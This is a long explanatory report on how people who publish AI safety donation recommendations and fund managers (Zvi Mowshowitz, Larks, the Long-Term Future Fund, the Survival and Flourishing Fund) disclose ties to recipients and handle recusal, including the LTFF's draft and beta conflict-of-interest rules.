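# Conflicts of interest among people who publish AI safety donation recommendations

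## Who recommends AI safety charities, and how are they tied to the recipients?

AI safety charities try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Some study how AI models work or test them for dangerous abilities. Others lobby governments, train new researchers, or run the websites and venues where people in the field meet. Outsiders find this work hard to judge, so many donors turn to a fairly small group of advisers. These advisers have often worked with the charities, sat on their boards, funded them or made friends with their staff. Such ties can bias their advice, but can also give them the inside knowledge that makes it useful.

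A recommender is anyone who advises others where to give. A recipient is the organisation or person that would get the money.

### The recommenders

People who publish lists are the easiest recommenders to find. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reviewed dozens of organisations, many of them working on AI, and gave most of them a confidence level and a rough estimate of how much money they could use. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he had not had time for a 2026 edition and promised a shorter set of top picks, placed after a fundraising letter from his own charity, Balsa Research. Lists vary a lot in how thoroughly they are checked. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) told readers that the groups themselves wrote most of the entries and that nobody had independently verified the claims. Gates also disclosed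 having founded a group in the same field.

Managers of pooled funds choose recipients on donors' behalf. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small team picks the grants, many of which go to individuals. According to the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) report, six people, three of them temporary "guest managers", handled a batch of 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. Manifund, an online funding platform, instead gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who each decide alone and explain their choices in public.

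Evaluators in grant rounds advise a handful of large funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invites recommenders to study a pool of applications and state how much they would value each additional dollar given to each applicant. An algorithm turns those statements into proposed grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other funders. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced in *Lightcone Commons* a second platform based on the same principle. Funders there rank the evaluators they trust, evaluators rank the projects, and each evaluator receives 2% of the money given on their advice.

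Staff at large foundations direct most AI safety funding. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, reports that Coefficient Giving made 226 grants for AI safety in 2025, worth about $400 million, and has 70 staff working on the subject. These staff advise a few very rich funders, chiefly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but many of the grants are public, and small donors can treat them as recommendations.

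### Why small donors lean on them

AI safety donors have no equivalent of GiveWell, which uses field trials and health data to estimate what a charity, such as one that prevents malaria deaths, achieves per dollar. Most AI safety charities aim to prevent a disaster that is perhaps years away, and nobody can count disasters that don't happen. Lightcone Commons tells prospective funders that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad ones, and fewer still that applicants cannot game. Mowshowitz wrote of one group working on international AI governance that talk and useful work can look the same for a long time.

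Some of the evidence is also private, so readers cannot check it. Mowshowitz, for example, credits one organisation with helping to improve safety practices at a major AI lab, based on information he agreed to keep confidential.

Choosing where to give also takes time. Habryka advises funders on his platform to set aside about 50 hours if they want to choose organisations directly, about 10 if they only want to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and two or three if they bring their own evaluator. Those figures are for people who give $100,000 or more a year. Someone with $1,000 to give cannot sensibly spend a working week on it, and Mowshowitz tells small donors to do only as much checking as is worth the time.

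Small donors also have a harder time than rich ones finding out about ties. A commenter on one of the LTFF's policy drafts compared the fund to a company listed on a stock exchange. A foundation that serves a few funders can tell them things in private, and those funders have influence over its staff, whereas the LTFF's donors know only what the fund publishes.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

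Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and their official duties. A recommender has a conflict when their private interests or relationships could sway their advice, or could look to a reasonable outsider as if they might, whether or not the advice was affected. The term does not imply wrongdoing.

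The foundation distinguishes situational conflicts from relational ones. If a grantee offers to pay for a staff member's trip to a conference, the conflict is situational, and the staff member can end it by declining. A staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee has a relational conflict, which lasts as long as both the marriage and the job do. Most ties around AI safety donations are relational, so a recommender can rarely refuse them.

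That leaves two main responses, disclosure and recusal. Disclosure means telling others about the tie, either internally to colleagues or publicly to donors and readers. Recusal means staying out of the vote, and sometimes the discussion as well. The LTFF's 2021 report has a clear example of both. Evan Hubinger, one of the guest managers, was mentoring an applicant who wanted a year's funding for independent research. He took no part in the vote or the final discussion, and the fund disclosed the tie in a note above its account of the grant.

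### The kinds of tie

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules were designed around financial ties. A recommender may draw a salary from a recipient, depend on it for grants, or sit on its board. Board members are often unpaid, but they share responsibility for keeping the organisation running, so they have a stake in its fundraising. Mowshowitz sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop organisation that appears on his list. Ryan Kidd co-leads MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that is also on Mowshowitz's list, and he gives away money as a Manifund regrantor. Shares in AI companies are also a financial interest, though they tie a recommender to the industry more than to any one recipient.

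Household and family ties cover partners, former partners, relatives and people who share a home. These ties often involve money. If a recommender's partner works for a recipient, a grant to that recipient may help pay the couple's rent.

Friendship and collaboration are more common and harder to define. A recommender and a recipient may have written a paper together, or one may have mentored the other. Gratitude can also tie them. In a draft policy, the LTFF's managers thought a major past favour could be reason enough to disclose, such as emotional support in a hard time or a large donation to an organisation close to the manager.

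Recommenders can also have a private reason to mark an applicant down, if they have quarrelled with the applicant or their own organisation competes with it for users or donations. Readers seldom look for this conflict, because a missing recommendation gives them nothing to question. The conflict is common, because anyone who runs a charity in the field and also evaluates others is judging organisations that draw on the same donors.

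### How a small field produces the overlap

The LTFF's managers wrote in *Request for Feedback*, the draft policy they opened to public comment, that they expected "a significant fraction" of their grants to go to people or organisations with whom they had a past relationship. They attributed this to the nature of the field.

In its report, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) called AI safety "still a fairly small field" and said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had influenced a large fraction of the people in it. The field has grown a great deal since 2021, and the money has grown faster than the number of people who direct it. The eleven funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* together expected to give roughly $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026, with about 110 full-time staff between them. These totals are approximate because many of the figures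 are best guesses and some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving has 70 of the staff, and the LTFF has one.

With so few people involved, the same names appear among both recommenders and recipients. Four of the six people who managed the LTFF in spring 2021 are connected to recipients in Mowshowitz's 2025 list. Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, and Adam Gleave leads the research group FAR AI. Daniel Eth is involved in a polling and lobbying organisation, and Hubinger advises an interpretability group. These ties don't suggest that anyone acted improperly in 2021. People who can judge AI safety work well enough to run a fund tend to do such work themselves, and four years is long enough to start or join an organisation.

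Funds also have financial ties to one another. In 2021 the LTFF applied to the SFF for a grant of $1–1.5 million, a large sum for a fund that had spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. The LTFF's income for the year therefore depended partly on the judgement of other recommenders in the same field. The LTFF had also awarded $200,000 to a new AI safety lab at Cambridge and thought the SFF would probably want to fund it too. The funds agreed that the first $120,000 of anything the SFF gave the lab would go back to the LTFF. This arrangement was reasonable, and the LTFF published it, but it meant that an SFF recommender who argued for funding the lab was also arguing for up to $120,000 to go to the LTFF.

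By 2026 the LTFF was helping to fund Lightcone Commons, contributing about $2 million to its first round, according to Habryka's announcement. Tallinn was contributing $10 million, on the condition that the platform find another $10 million elsewhere. The evaluators included Caleb Parikh, the head of the LTFF; Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that raises money from donors in this field; and Habryka, whose organisation operates the platform, collects a 3% fee on the grants, and seeks donations for its other projects.

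The Effective Institutions Project both raises money for its own AI governance work and advises wealthy donors on where to give, including on AI safety. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* lists it once for each role. Mowshowitz has high confidence in its governance work and thinks it could use between $250,000 and $2 million. He reports that it already advises several major donors and would like to advise more. He had not had the chance to review the advisory work, and his high confidence in it came from what he had seen of the organisation in other areas. He gives no sign that the project steers clients towards itself, but he also doesn't explain how it handles the potential conflict of interest, which a client would want to know.

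### Four ways a tie can act on advice

Ties affect recommendations before any evaluation starts, because they influence who comes to mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described an SFF round with more than 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours per recommender, or under nine minutes per application. He spent more than the required time and still felt short of it, although he had already evaluated many of the applicants. An applicant the recommender has already evaluated starts well ahead of a stranger, who has to use that time to explain who they are. Another grantmaker, in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, reports a preference for funding people already seen "doing good things in the wild" over people with good applications. The same grantmaker often goes on to mentor those people and introduce them to others, so a grant creates a closer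 tie and makes the recipient more likely to come to mind next time.

Ties also affect how a recommender reads the evidence, much of which is ambiguous when results are hard to measure. A recommender may put a friend's missed deadline down to ambition but a stranger's down to disorganisation. Ties to people who endorse the recipient can matter too. Mowshowitz saw "plenty of signs" that one small institute's project was "rather bonkers", but listed it with low confidence, partly because people he trusts had strongly endorsed it. A Manifund regrantor who gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney described his view of it as extremely heavily influenced by colleagues. Both men were open about this, and both may well be right. But in a close-knit field, several endorsements can go back to one person's impression, and readers will mistake them for independent support.

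Published recommendations can leave out criticism. Mowshowitz says that he gives his full opinion on every organisation he lists, and that he silently leaves out those for which he expects his full opinion would do more harm than good. The LTFF showed its reports to grantees before publication and considered their preferences when deciding what to include. There are decent motives for both practices, since harsh public criticism can sink a small organisation or embarrass a student. But Mowshowitz also leaves out organisations he had no time to study, so readers can't tell whether an absence from his list reflects serious doubt or no opinion. These policies apply to strangers as much as friends, but a tie could still affect when a recommender decides to withhold criticism, because the harm is easier to see when it would fall on someone they know.

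Finally, a recommender who gives a negative verdict may lose a friendship, a comfortable home life, a job or next year's grant, depending on the tie. The LTFF's managers had this in mind when they suggested disclosure for anyone who expects to find it "unusually emotionally difficult to turn down a grant". A fund with a pending application to another funder has a similar reason to be tactful about that funder and its favourite projects. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn a fee of 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 on $1 million. The fee doesn't favour any particular recipient, but an evaluator earns nothing for deciding that the whole pool is weak and telling funders to keep their money.

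Mowshowitz worries about the same pressure from the funder's side. He writes that people who start giving money away have good reason to fear for their ability to have normal friendships and conversations, because everyone they talk to may be pitching them. Tallinn set up the SFF in large part so that he could truthfully say he did not control the decisions. Mowshowitz thinks his own years as an SFF recommender have not done this damage, though he intends to watch for it on the new platform. This is his own account, and people are badly placed to notice such damage in their own lives.

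### Why the same tie can bring better information

There is a serious case for ties between grantmakers and recipients. Habryka told commenters on the LTFF's draft policy that for most grants, only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the people to judge whether it was a good idea, and that these were usually the managers most likely to have a conflict. The fund's managers all worked part-time and could realistically discuss a grant as a whole team for no more than an hour. A colleague who had worked with the applicant for a year could not pass on everything they had learned in that time.

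In a related argument to donors, Mowshowitz says that opportunities that look good on paper to everyone have probably been funded already, so those still in public view are disproportionately ones that other funders passed over. Economists call this adverse selection. Someone who knows of good work that big funders haven't heard of can avoid the problem, because they know why the work lacks funding. On this view, it is often best to give to people you know, and a recommender with no ties would have to choose from what other funders had passed over.

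Mowshowitz says he is on CFAR's board both because its leader asked him and because he thinks the organisation is a worthwhile use of his time. If so, at least part of his good opinion of CFAR came before the board seat. People join, fund and befriend organisations they already admire, so recommenders would praise their friends whether friendship had no effect on their judgement or a large one.

Hubinger's relationship with his mentee kept him out of the vote on the grant, but it was also part of the case for funding the mentee. Gleave, who wrote up the decision, was wary of paying people to do research alone. He made an exception partly because Hubinger was spending about an hour a week with the applicant, which would provide accountability and a second perspective.

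## What do the authors of public donation lists disclose?

When Hubinger stepped aside from the decision on his mentee, other Long-Term Future Fund managers could vote in his place, and the fund could note the tie in its report. People who write donation lists alone have no colleagues to take over, and no employer or fund tells them what to disclose. An author with a tie to a charity can leave it off the list, in which case readers don't learn what the author knows about it, or include it and mention the tie. Authors vary widely in how much they disclose, and one of the most careful could not tell readers very much.

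### Larks and the limits of naming every tie

Larks, who publishes under that name alone, reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. Each review compared an organisation's research over the past year with its budget. In the early years Larks knew of nobody else who compared the charities side by side.

Larks was initially strict about other people's conflicts of interest. In 2016, Larks called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) painful to read, arguing that analysts should not share a house with the people they assess. Larks also objected that MIRI's lead researcher was spending much of his working time writing for a start-up in which he held a significant stake.

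Larks's own ties were few in 2016. That year's review ended with a short disclosure of an old internship at MIRI, a brief spell of volunteering for another charity, a job application to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and friends at many of the organisations. Larks then decided to give mainly to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, both organisations with which Larks had a personal history. Readers had some protection, because Larks gave detailed opinions of individual papers, which anyone could compare with the papers themselves, and wrote the final choice in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their own minds before seeing it.

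The 2017 disclosure was more precise. Larks had friends at five of the main organisations but none at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group, and suggested that readers who worried about bias give GCRI extra weight. Larks added that having no friends there meant knowing less about it. Larks also reported having no financial ties to the organisations apart from donations, and never having been romantically involved with anyone who had been at one of them. Few authors say which ties they don't have, but it helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether an author has no such tie or has chosen not to mention it.

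That year Larks decided to give significant sums to MIRI and GCRI. A suspicious reader could attribute the gift to MIRI partly to friendship, but not the gift to GCRI. The disclosure therefore let readers use the ranking even if they distrusted part of it.

Larks acquired many conflicts of interest during 2021, and another ethical constraint ruled out disclosing all of them individually. In a notice near the top of that year's review, Larks instead asked readers to assume that Larks might have a conflict with any organisation in it. Larks did not explain the constraint. One guess is that it was a promise of confidentiality, since most ties involve a second person who may not want them made public.

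The notice was honest, and it was probably the best Larks could do without breaking a commitment to someone else, but it was much less useful than the 2017 disclosure. Readers couldn't tell which ties were close, which were trivial, or whether any of them gave Larks a reason to be harsh. They could trust every recommendation a little less, but that would leave the organisations in the same order, so it wouldn't help them choose between charities.

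In August 2022, Larks announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the reviews would end. Larks cited "a lot of conflicts of interests" as one reason, along with being busy and no longer needing the reviews to stay involved in the community.

The remaining reason was that large funders had made the reviews less useful to small donors. If a large funder already supports a charity, a small gift mostly lets the funder give less. If large funders have considered and rejected a charity, a small donor who disagrees is quite likely to be wrong. Larks also doubted their own ability to help with small organisations that large funders had never heard of.

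Larks did not rank these reasons, so the conflicts may not have been decisive. One commenter suggested hiring a research assistant, which would have saved time but left the conflicts in place. Another thought the reviews might be worth more than ever because many more decisions now depended on good information. Larks had hoped that someone else might take over, but a successor would need to know the field well, and people who learn it that well tend to acquire the same conflicts.

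### A donor who estimated his own bias

In 2024 an independent donor looked for advice on AI policy charities. He found no grantmaker he trusted enough to follow and noted that Larks had not published a review for some time, so he reviewed 28 organisations himself, spending an hour or two on each. He published his opinions along with his planned donations.

He disclosed friends at two of the organizations: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Palisade Research, which builds demonstrations of what AI systems can do when misused. He had acquaintances at four more, and warned that he might have missed others because he is bad at keeping track of where his friends work. He learned that his friend worked at METR only after writing that part of the review, so the friendship cannot have shaped his first opinion.

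He went further than most authors do in disclosing his ties to Palisade. He ranked it fourth, just behind a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, and said he was nearly indifferent between the two. He believed that knowing people at Palisade biased him in its favour, and that he might have ranked it third if he had not tried to resist that bias. Readers could not check his estimate of the bias, about one place in the ranking, but they could see what he had corrected for and decide whether it was enough.

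He planned to give $40,000, including $30,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests against the development of advanced AI, and $5,000 to its sister organisation PauseAI Global. He gave many reasons for preferring PauseAI US, including that hardly anyone else funded protests. He also listed PauseAI among the places where he had acquaintances, a much weaker tie than friendship. But he did not discuss whether this had affected his choice, although he had explained the effect of a tie to a charity he wasn't going to fund.

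In 2025 he published a second review. He again planned to give $40,000, this time all to PauseAI US, and he called Palisade one of his favourite AI safety charities. The main text does not mention the friendships. He may have thought one disclosure was enough, but many readers open only the latest review. One commenter credited the donor's posts with inspiring much of almost $30,000 in donations over the previous year, of which 70% had gone to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade.

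### Which ties does Mowshowitz call conflicts?

The 2025 list by Mowshowitz is far longer, with 83 entries, including two for the Effective Institutions Project. It opens with a section called "Organizations that Are Literally Me", which covers his charity Balsa Research and his blog, and he gives both high confidence. This is the most blatant conflict on the list, but probably one of the least harmful. The heading makes it clear, and he tells readers who aren't interested to skip the section. Balsa works mainly on American shipping law, so it hardly competes with the AI safety charities further down the list. He does not plan to take a salary from Balsa unless donations grow substantially, and he says the blog needs no more money, though he would welcome it.

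His main income is harder to assess because it comes from anonymous donors, who pay him to write full time. Mowshowitz says they give him their opinions when they talk but never try to influence his decisions, and that he feels no pressure to justify his work to them. That may well be true, but readers can't find out whether any of these donors also runs or funds a charity on the list. They therefore can't tell whether his income creates a tie at all, whereas Larks's readers in 2021 knew that there were ties but not which ones.

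Readers can trace one part of how Mowshowitz is funded. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and long internet outages, helps get the money to him. He thanks the foundation, cites its help with his funding as one sign that it makes good decisions, and warns readers about the conflict of interest. He lists it with high confidence.

Mowshowitz gives the same kind of warning about CFAR, the workshop charity on whose board he sits, and Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick across all categories. CFAR used to be Lightcone's parent organisation and still has some links to it. He also publishes on Lightcone's forum, LessWrong, has enjoyed events at its venue, and has known everyone involved for a long time. He lists these ties and says he has a conflict, then in the next sentence calls Lightcone his "clear number one".

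He discloses his ties in full, but doesn't say whether Lightcone would still come first if he had no history with it, or which organisation would replace it. He partly answers this in his entry on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the 2024 SFF applications where he had no conflict, he judged this one the most obviously worth funding. A reader who wanted to set his conflicts aside could therefore start with that group, but it didn't need money when he published the list.

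At least eight more entries mention a tie without calling it a conflict. Mowshowitz has advised or worked with the Secure AI Project, which supports AI whistleblowers, and the Foresight Institute. He has helped fund two mathematical research groups, Orthogonal and the Topos Institute. He has served as a recommender for SFF three times, and he gives away money through Manifund. Another entry covers the Bramble Center, a spin-off from CFAR. Its leader, Anna Salamon, also leads CFAR and asked him to join its board.

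Most of these ties are weaker than a board seat, and he mentions them openly, but he doesn't always explain how they bear on his recommendations. SFF is the regranting organisation he would choose for a large sum, and he argues that a bigger budget could help it give its recommenders more resources. He doesn't point out that he might benefit as one of those recommenders. His tie to Manifund is plainer, because he invites readers to give him money to distribute there. He admits that he is short of time and would mostly rely on what he already knows.

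Entries with a tie to Mowshowitz get high ratings more often than the rest of his list. Excluding his own two projects, 11 entries have a tie, counting the three he calls conflicts. He gives high confidence to eight of those 11 and to 28 of the other 70, or 40%. The numbers are small and depend on what counts as a tie. They also don't show bias, because Mowshowitz defines high confidence as having enough information to be sure that an organisation is at least a good pick, and he naturally has more information about people he works with. Readers who want to know whether a tie swayed him have to look at the reasons he gives for each entry.

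Some of those reasons are reassuring. He reports that his sources have become less enthusiastic about Orthogonal, even though he helped fund it and might want that decision to look right. He puts the Foresight Institute in the low-confidence group and Manifund in the middle one.

### Ties of the people who vouch

Mowshowitz discloses only his own ties, but he often relies on other people's judgement. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he described how he assessed more than 100 applications, knowing his decisions would direct around $1 million. He read most of them once and quickly ruled them out. For the more promising ones, he might spend 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as a major achievement he could verify, or someone he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it.

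He asked whether this created an insider-versus-outsider problem and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He had tried to correct for it but suspected he had not done enough. SFF's conflict-of-interest rules applied to his decisions in the grant round and not to what he published later, but the 2025 list draws on what he learned in that round and the next.

Several entries on the list rely on the opinions of people he doesn't name. He included a group in Cape Town because one person whose opinion he values strongly endorsed it, and an African training programme on a similar basis. He cited "confirmation" that several research teams were doing good work, but didn't say who gave it. People speak more freely when nobody will quote them, so this may have got him better information. But readers can't find out whether an unnamed endorser used to work for the charity, funds it, or lives with its founder.

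In his entry on Timaeus, an interpretability group, Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger and two other researchers have praised it highly, and he also lists Hubinger as one of its advisers. Because he names the endorsers, readers can see that one of the three has a tie to the group, and can give more weight to the other two or look into them as well.

His own experience may also affect how he judges funders. He has low confidence in the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because he doesn't know how far its process favours insiders. He has high confidence in SFF, although he has said that his own decisions there favoured insiders. He has other reasons to prefer SFF, and he has seen its process from the inside, while he knows the Long-Term Future Fund mostly from what it publishes. An outsider can't tell how much of the difference in his confidence comes from knowing more about SFF and how much from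 simply being familiar with it.

### What readers can't learn from silence

Mowshowitz has left charities out without comment since his first list, which he called "purely positive" in his 2024 account. He left some charities off the 2025 list at their request. He tells readers not to take an absence as criticism, and says even low confidence is high praise.

Leaving out the bad reviews makes it harder to judge the effect of the author's ties. An author might have the same mild doubts about two charities, one run by a friend and the other by a stranger. If the author lists the friend's charity with low confidence and leaves out the stranger's, everything published may be true, but readers won't know that the friendship made a difference. Nothing suggests that Mowshowitz did this, and he might even be harder on his friends. But readers could only check by comparing the charities he listed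 with those he rejected, and he doesn't publish the rejections.

The policy also limits what he can disclose. He could not mention a tie to a charity he had left out, such as an old quarrel with its founder, without revealing that he had considered the charity and said nothing about it. His disclosures therefore cover only ties to organisations he likes.

The independent donor did publish his rejections. In 2024 he named five organisations that he would not fund, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank where he had acquaintances. Readers could see that knowing people there had not stopped him from rejecting it. He also rejected The Future Society, a policy group that Mowshowitz lists with high confidence, because he thought most of its work had little to do with the risk of extinction. A reader who saw only the positive list would miss that objection.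 However, Mowshowitz's policy probably makes charities more willing to talk to him.

Larks had worried about this kind of silence in 2018. Most researchers avoided criticising poor work in public, and Larks largely did the same but thought the custom had a drawback. Several times, Larks had learned only by chance that people had convincing criticisms of work Larks respected. People with the right friends hear such criticism in private, while small donors outside those circles have to rely on what authors publish. Mowshowitz says he might endorse some unlisted charities if asked, so a donor with a particular charity in mind could ask him.

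The groups in Gates's 2026 listing of grassroots groups mostly describe themselves, so a typical entry is written by the group that would receive the donation. Gates was open about this, and readers are unlikely to mistake such an entry for an independent review.

The table compares what the three people who wrote ranked or rated lists disclosed. It separates the ties that Mowshowitz calls conflicts from those he only mentions.

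| Author and year | Tie named | Strength stated | Effect on ranking explained | Income source given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larks, 2017 | Yes, and some missing ties too | Yes | Partly: suggests extra weight for GCRI, where Larks had no friends | Mentions a job, not the employer |
| Larks, 2021 | No: readers should assume a conflict anywhere | No | No | Mentions a job, not the employer |
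| Independent donor, 2024 | Yes | Yes: friends or acquaintances | For Palisade only: perhaps one place | Not in the main text |
| Independent donor, 2025 | Not in the main text | No | No | Not in the main text |
| Mowshowitz, 2025: own projects and three declared conflicts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but the donors are anonymous |
| Mowshowitz, 2025: eight other ties | Yes, but not as conflicts | Briefly | No | Yes, but the donors are anonymous |

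## What disclosure and recusal rules have funds adopted?

Authors who publish alone decide for themselves which ties to mention, but a fund manager can tell colleagues about a tie and leave the decision to them. Several AI safety funds have written rules for this. Most expect managers to disclose close ties to someone inside the fund, but they disagree about who should then decide how to respond, and donors can usually see very little of the process.

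### The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft

The most detailed rules are in *Request for Feedback*, the draft that Habryka posted for the LTFF in February 2020. It had three levels. Managers had to tell each other about some ties, and the fund had to publish some of those if it made the grant. The closest ties kept a manager from voting or could stop the grant altogether. The managers put few ties in that last group because they knew so many of the applicants, and they hoped to compensate by being open about the rest.

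| Manager's tie to the applicant | Can the manager vote? | Who learns of the tie? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner, now or within the past year | No | Colleagues |
| Close relative | No | Colleagues |
| Earlier partner, or a partner's other partner | Yes | The public, if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Housemate | Yes | The public, on the same conditions |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or gets money from it | Yes | The public, on the same conditions |
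| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | Yes | Colleagues; the draft is unclear about the public |
| Manager is assessing the applicant for another job or grant | Yes | Colleagues; the draft is unclear about the public |
| Ordinary friend | Yes | Nobody has to, though managers should mention it if relevant |

The thresholds were unusually exact. A past romance counted if it had lasted more than two weeks or more than three dates. A friend counted as close if the two people had spent at least about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in a small group. A joint project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. These numbers are a bit arbitrary, but they make it harder for a manager who would rather not disclose a tie to decide that it doesn't count.

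Managers also had a list of non-binding reasons to disclose. One was an imbalance of power, for instance if the applicant badly needed money or might donate to the manager's own project. Another was a shared intense experience, such as a week-long silent retreat.

The draft added to a general policy of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed the fund. The general policy, itself unfinished, dealt with jobs and money. It had a broad definition of a manager's "own organization":

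- any organisation that employed the manager, had done so in the past 12 months, or was likely to do so soon
- any organisation where the manager volunteered, sat on the board or had a similar advisory role
- any organisation in which the manager had a substantial financial interest
- any organisation that employed the manager's partner or close relative.

Fund managers could not propose a grant to their own organisation, and could take part in decisions on such grants only to argue against them. Letting them argue against a grant makes sense if people always favour organisations they are tied to. But a manager who had left an employer on bad terms six months earlier could have used this exception to oppose funding that employer.

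The two sets of rules conflicted when a manager's partner worked for an applicant. The general policy treated the applicant as the manager's own organisation, so the manager had to recuse themselves, while the LTFF draft allowed the manager to disclose the tie and vote. Habryka described the draft as an addition to the general policy, so the stricter rule presumably applied.

For most ties on the list, the manager with the tie decided whether to step aside. Habryka wanted colleagues to put more work into grants involving these ties and to veto any that seemed to result from one. He said that at the time, if the only managers strongly in favour of a grant had a weak conflict, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence but usually still counted their votes.

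Under the draft, donors would learn about a manager's housemate only if that manager voted and the fund made the grant. The fund would generally keep recusals and the ties behind them private, so donors would learn less when a manager took the more cautious course and recused. Donors would also not learn about ties to rejected applicants, although a manager's grudge could affect those decisions.

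### A recusal in spring 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report has a one-sentence note that Hubinger recused himself from his mentee's application, but the note gives no reason. Just below it, in an account of the grant, Gleave explains that the two had worked together since mid-2020 and that the applicant was asking for $60,000 to continue research with Hubinger.

Hubinger did more than the 2020 draft required by recusing himself. Under the draft, a collaboration with that much money at stake was significant, but managers only had to disclose such ties. The fund also exceeded the draft's requirements by publishing the recusal. But the note covers only the vote and the "final discussion", so Hubinger may have given his opinion of the applicant earlier. The note is also easy to miss, because the report opens with a list of all the grants, and the entry for this one doesn't mention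 Hubinger.

Readers could not check for ties to the recipients of some grants. The same report includes two grants to anonymous recipients, of $33,000 and $41,869. The fund also referred two more grants, totaling $120,000, to private funders, and noted that private donors' grants do not have to be reported publicly. Recipients may have good reasons to want privacy, but donors then have to rely entirely on the fund's internal rules.

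### The policy that the LTFF used

The 2020 draft does not seem to have come into force as Habryka wrote it. By early 2021, EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and its sister funds, was citing an unpublished conflict-of-interest policy. Readers asked to see it, and in January 2022 the head of EA Funds posted what he called a beta version.

Under this version, a manager with a possible conflict tells the fund's chair, and a chair with a conflict tells the executive director of EA Funds. Neither has to say whether the relationship is a romance or a friendship, but they can indicate how serious it is.

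By default, a manager with a conflict of interest stays out of both the discussion and the vote. They also give up access to the evaluation document without reading it, so that colleagues can write freely. If the tie is unusually close, such as a partner or best friend, colleagues vote in that document instead of the usual database. Colleagues can still ask the manager for information, and the manager can volunteer it, much as an outside referee would.

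If only a manager with a conflict of interest can judge an application, the fund tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that is difficult, the fund would rather have the conflicted manager evaluate it than get no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the executive director must first discuss the case and consider extra precautions. If a manager breaks the rules, the response can range from advice to be more careful to removal from the fund and the return of the grant money.

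In one of the policy's two examples, someone applies for money to do technical AI safety research, and the only manager who knows the research area is their housemate. Suitable grantmakers elsewhere are too busy, or the fund doesn't trust their judgement. The fund would discuss the conflict carefully, might involve its trustees, and might still make the grant.

The beta version was stricter than the 2020 draft about who could take part, but it gave donors less information. Habryka had wanted to let most managers with ties vote and to publish the ties. Under the beta version, those managers would usually recuse themselves, and the fund did not have to publish the tie or the recusal.

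In practice, EA Funds was more flexible than the written default. Later in 2022, its next head wrote that the beta version was still the most recent policy. He and the chairs often advised managers to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote. One EA Funds grantmaker at first recused themselves over even small conflicts. By then, they always did so for romantic partners, very likely for housemates and employers, and probably for close friends. They normally just disclosed other ties.

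The new head hoped to publish a polished policy but didn't know when he would have time, and none seems to have appeared since. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, managers' recommendations also had to pass an internal review at CEA after the merger. That gave people outside the fund a chance to catch problems but gave donors nothing more to check.

### What applies now that the LTFF is closing

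In August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing the fund. They planned to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, themselves, most of it through Lightcone Commons, the platform run by Habryka's organisation. The rest of the fund's money, about $0.9 million, would go to a successor at EA Funds. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* gives late 2026 as the intended date of the LTFF's last grant round, so the LTFF's handling of conflicts of interest still matters for a few million dollars.

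Habryka was on both sides of this arrangement. To avoid any perception of a conflict, Lightcone waived the usual fees, which total 5%, on the LTFF's contribution. If about $2 million passes through the platform, the waiver is worth around $100,000.

A commenter welcomed the waiver but pointed out that conflicts also affect who gets the money. The commenter expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. The waiver does not address those ties, and the managers did not explain in the announcement how they would handle them.

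The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Lundin (2026), who heads the fund, promised a full-time team, a public grants database and quarterly reports explaining a representative selection of grants in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Some grants will stay private and appear only in the totals. The announcement did not include a conflict-of-interest policy. EA Funds runs the new fund, so its internal policy presumably applies, but donors would have to ask whether the 2022 version is still in use. The first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026, and donors can check it for recusal notes.

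### How SFF recommenders vote on conflicts

The SFF has conflict rules but does not set them out in its recent round announcements. A past participant, commenting on *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, recalled policies on disclosure and conflicts but gave no details. The fullest description comes from a recommender in a late-2021 round that allocated $9.6 million.

In that round, the invited recommenders looked through the applications and declared any conflicts. At their first meeting they voted on all the declared conflicts, and they voted again if a new one came up later. Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and they could not fund that applicant.

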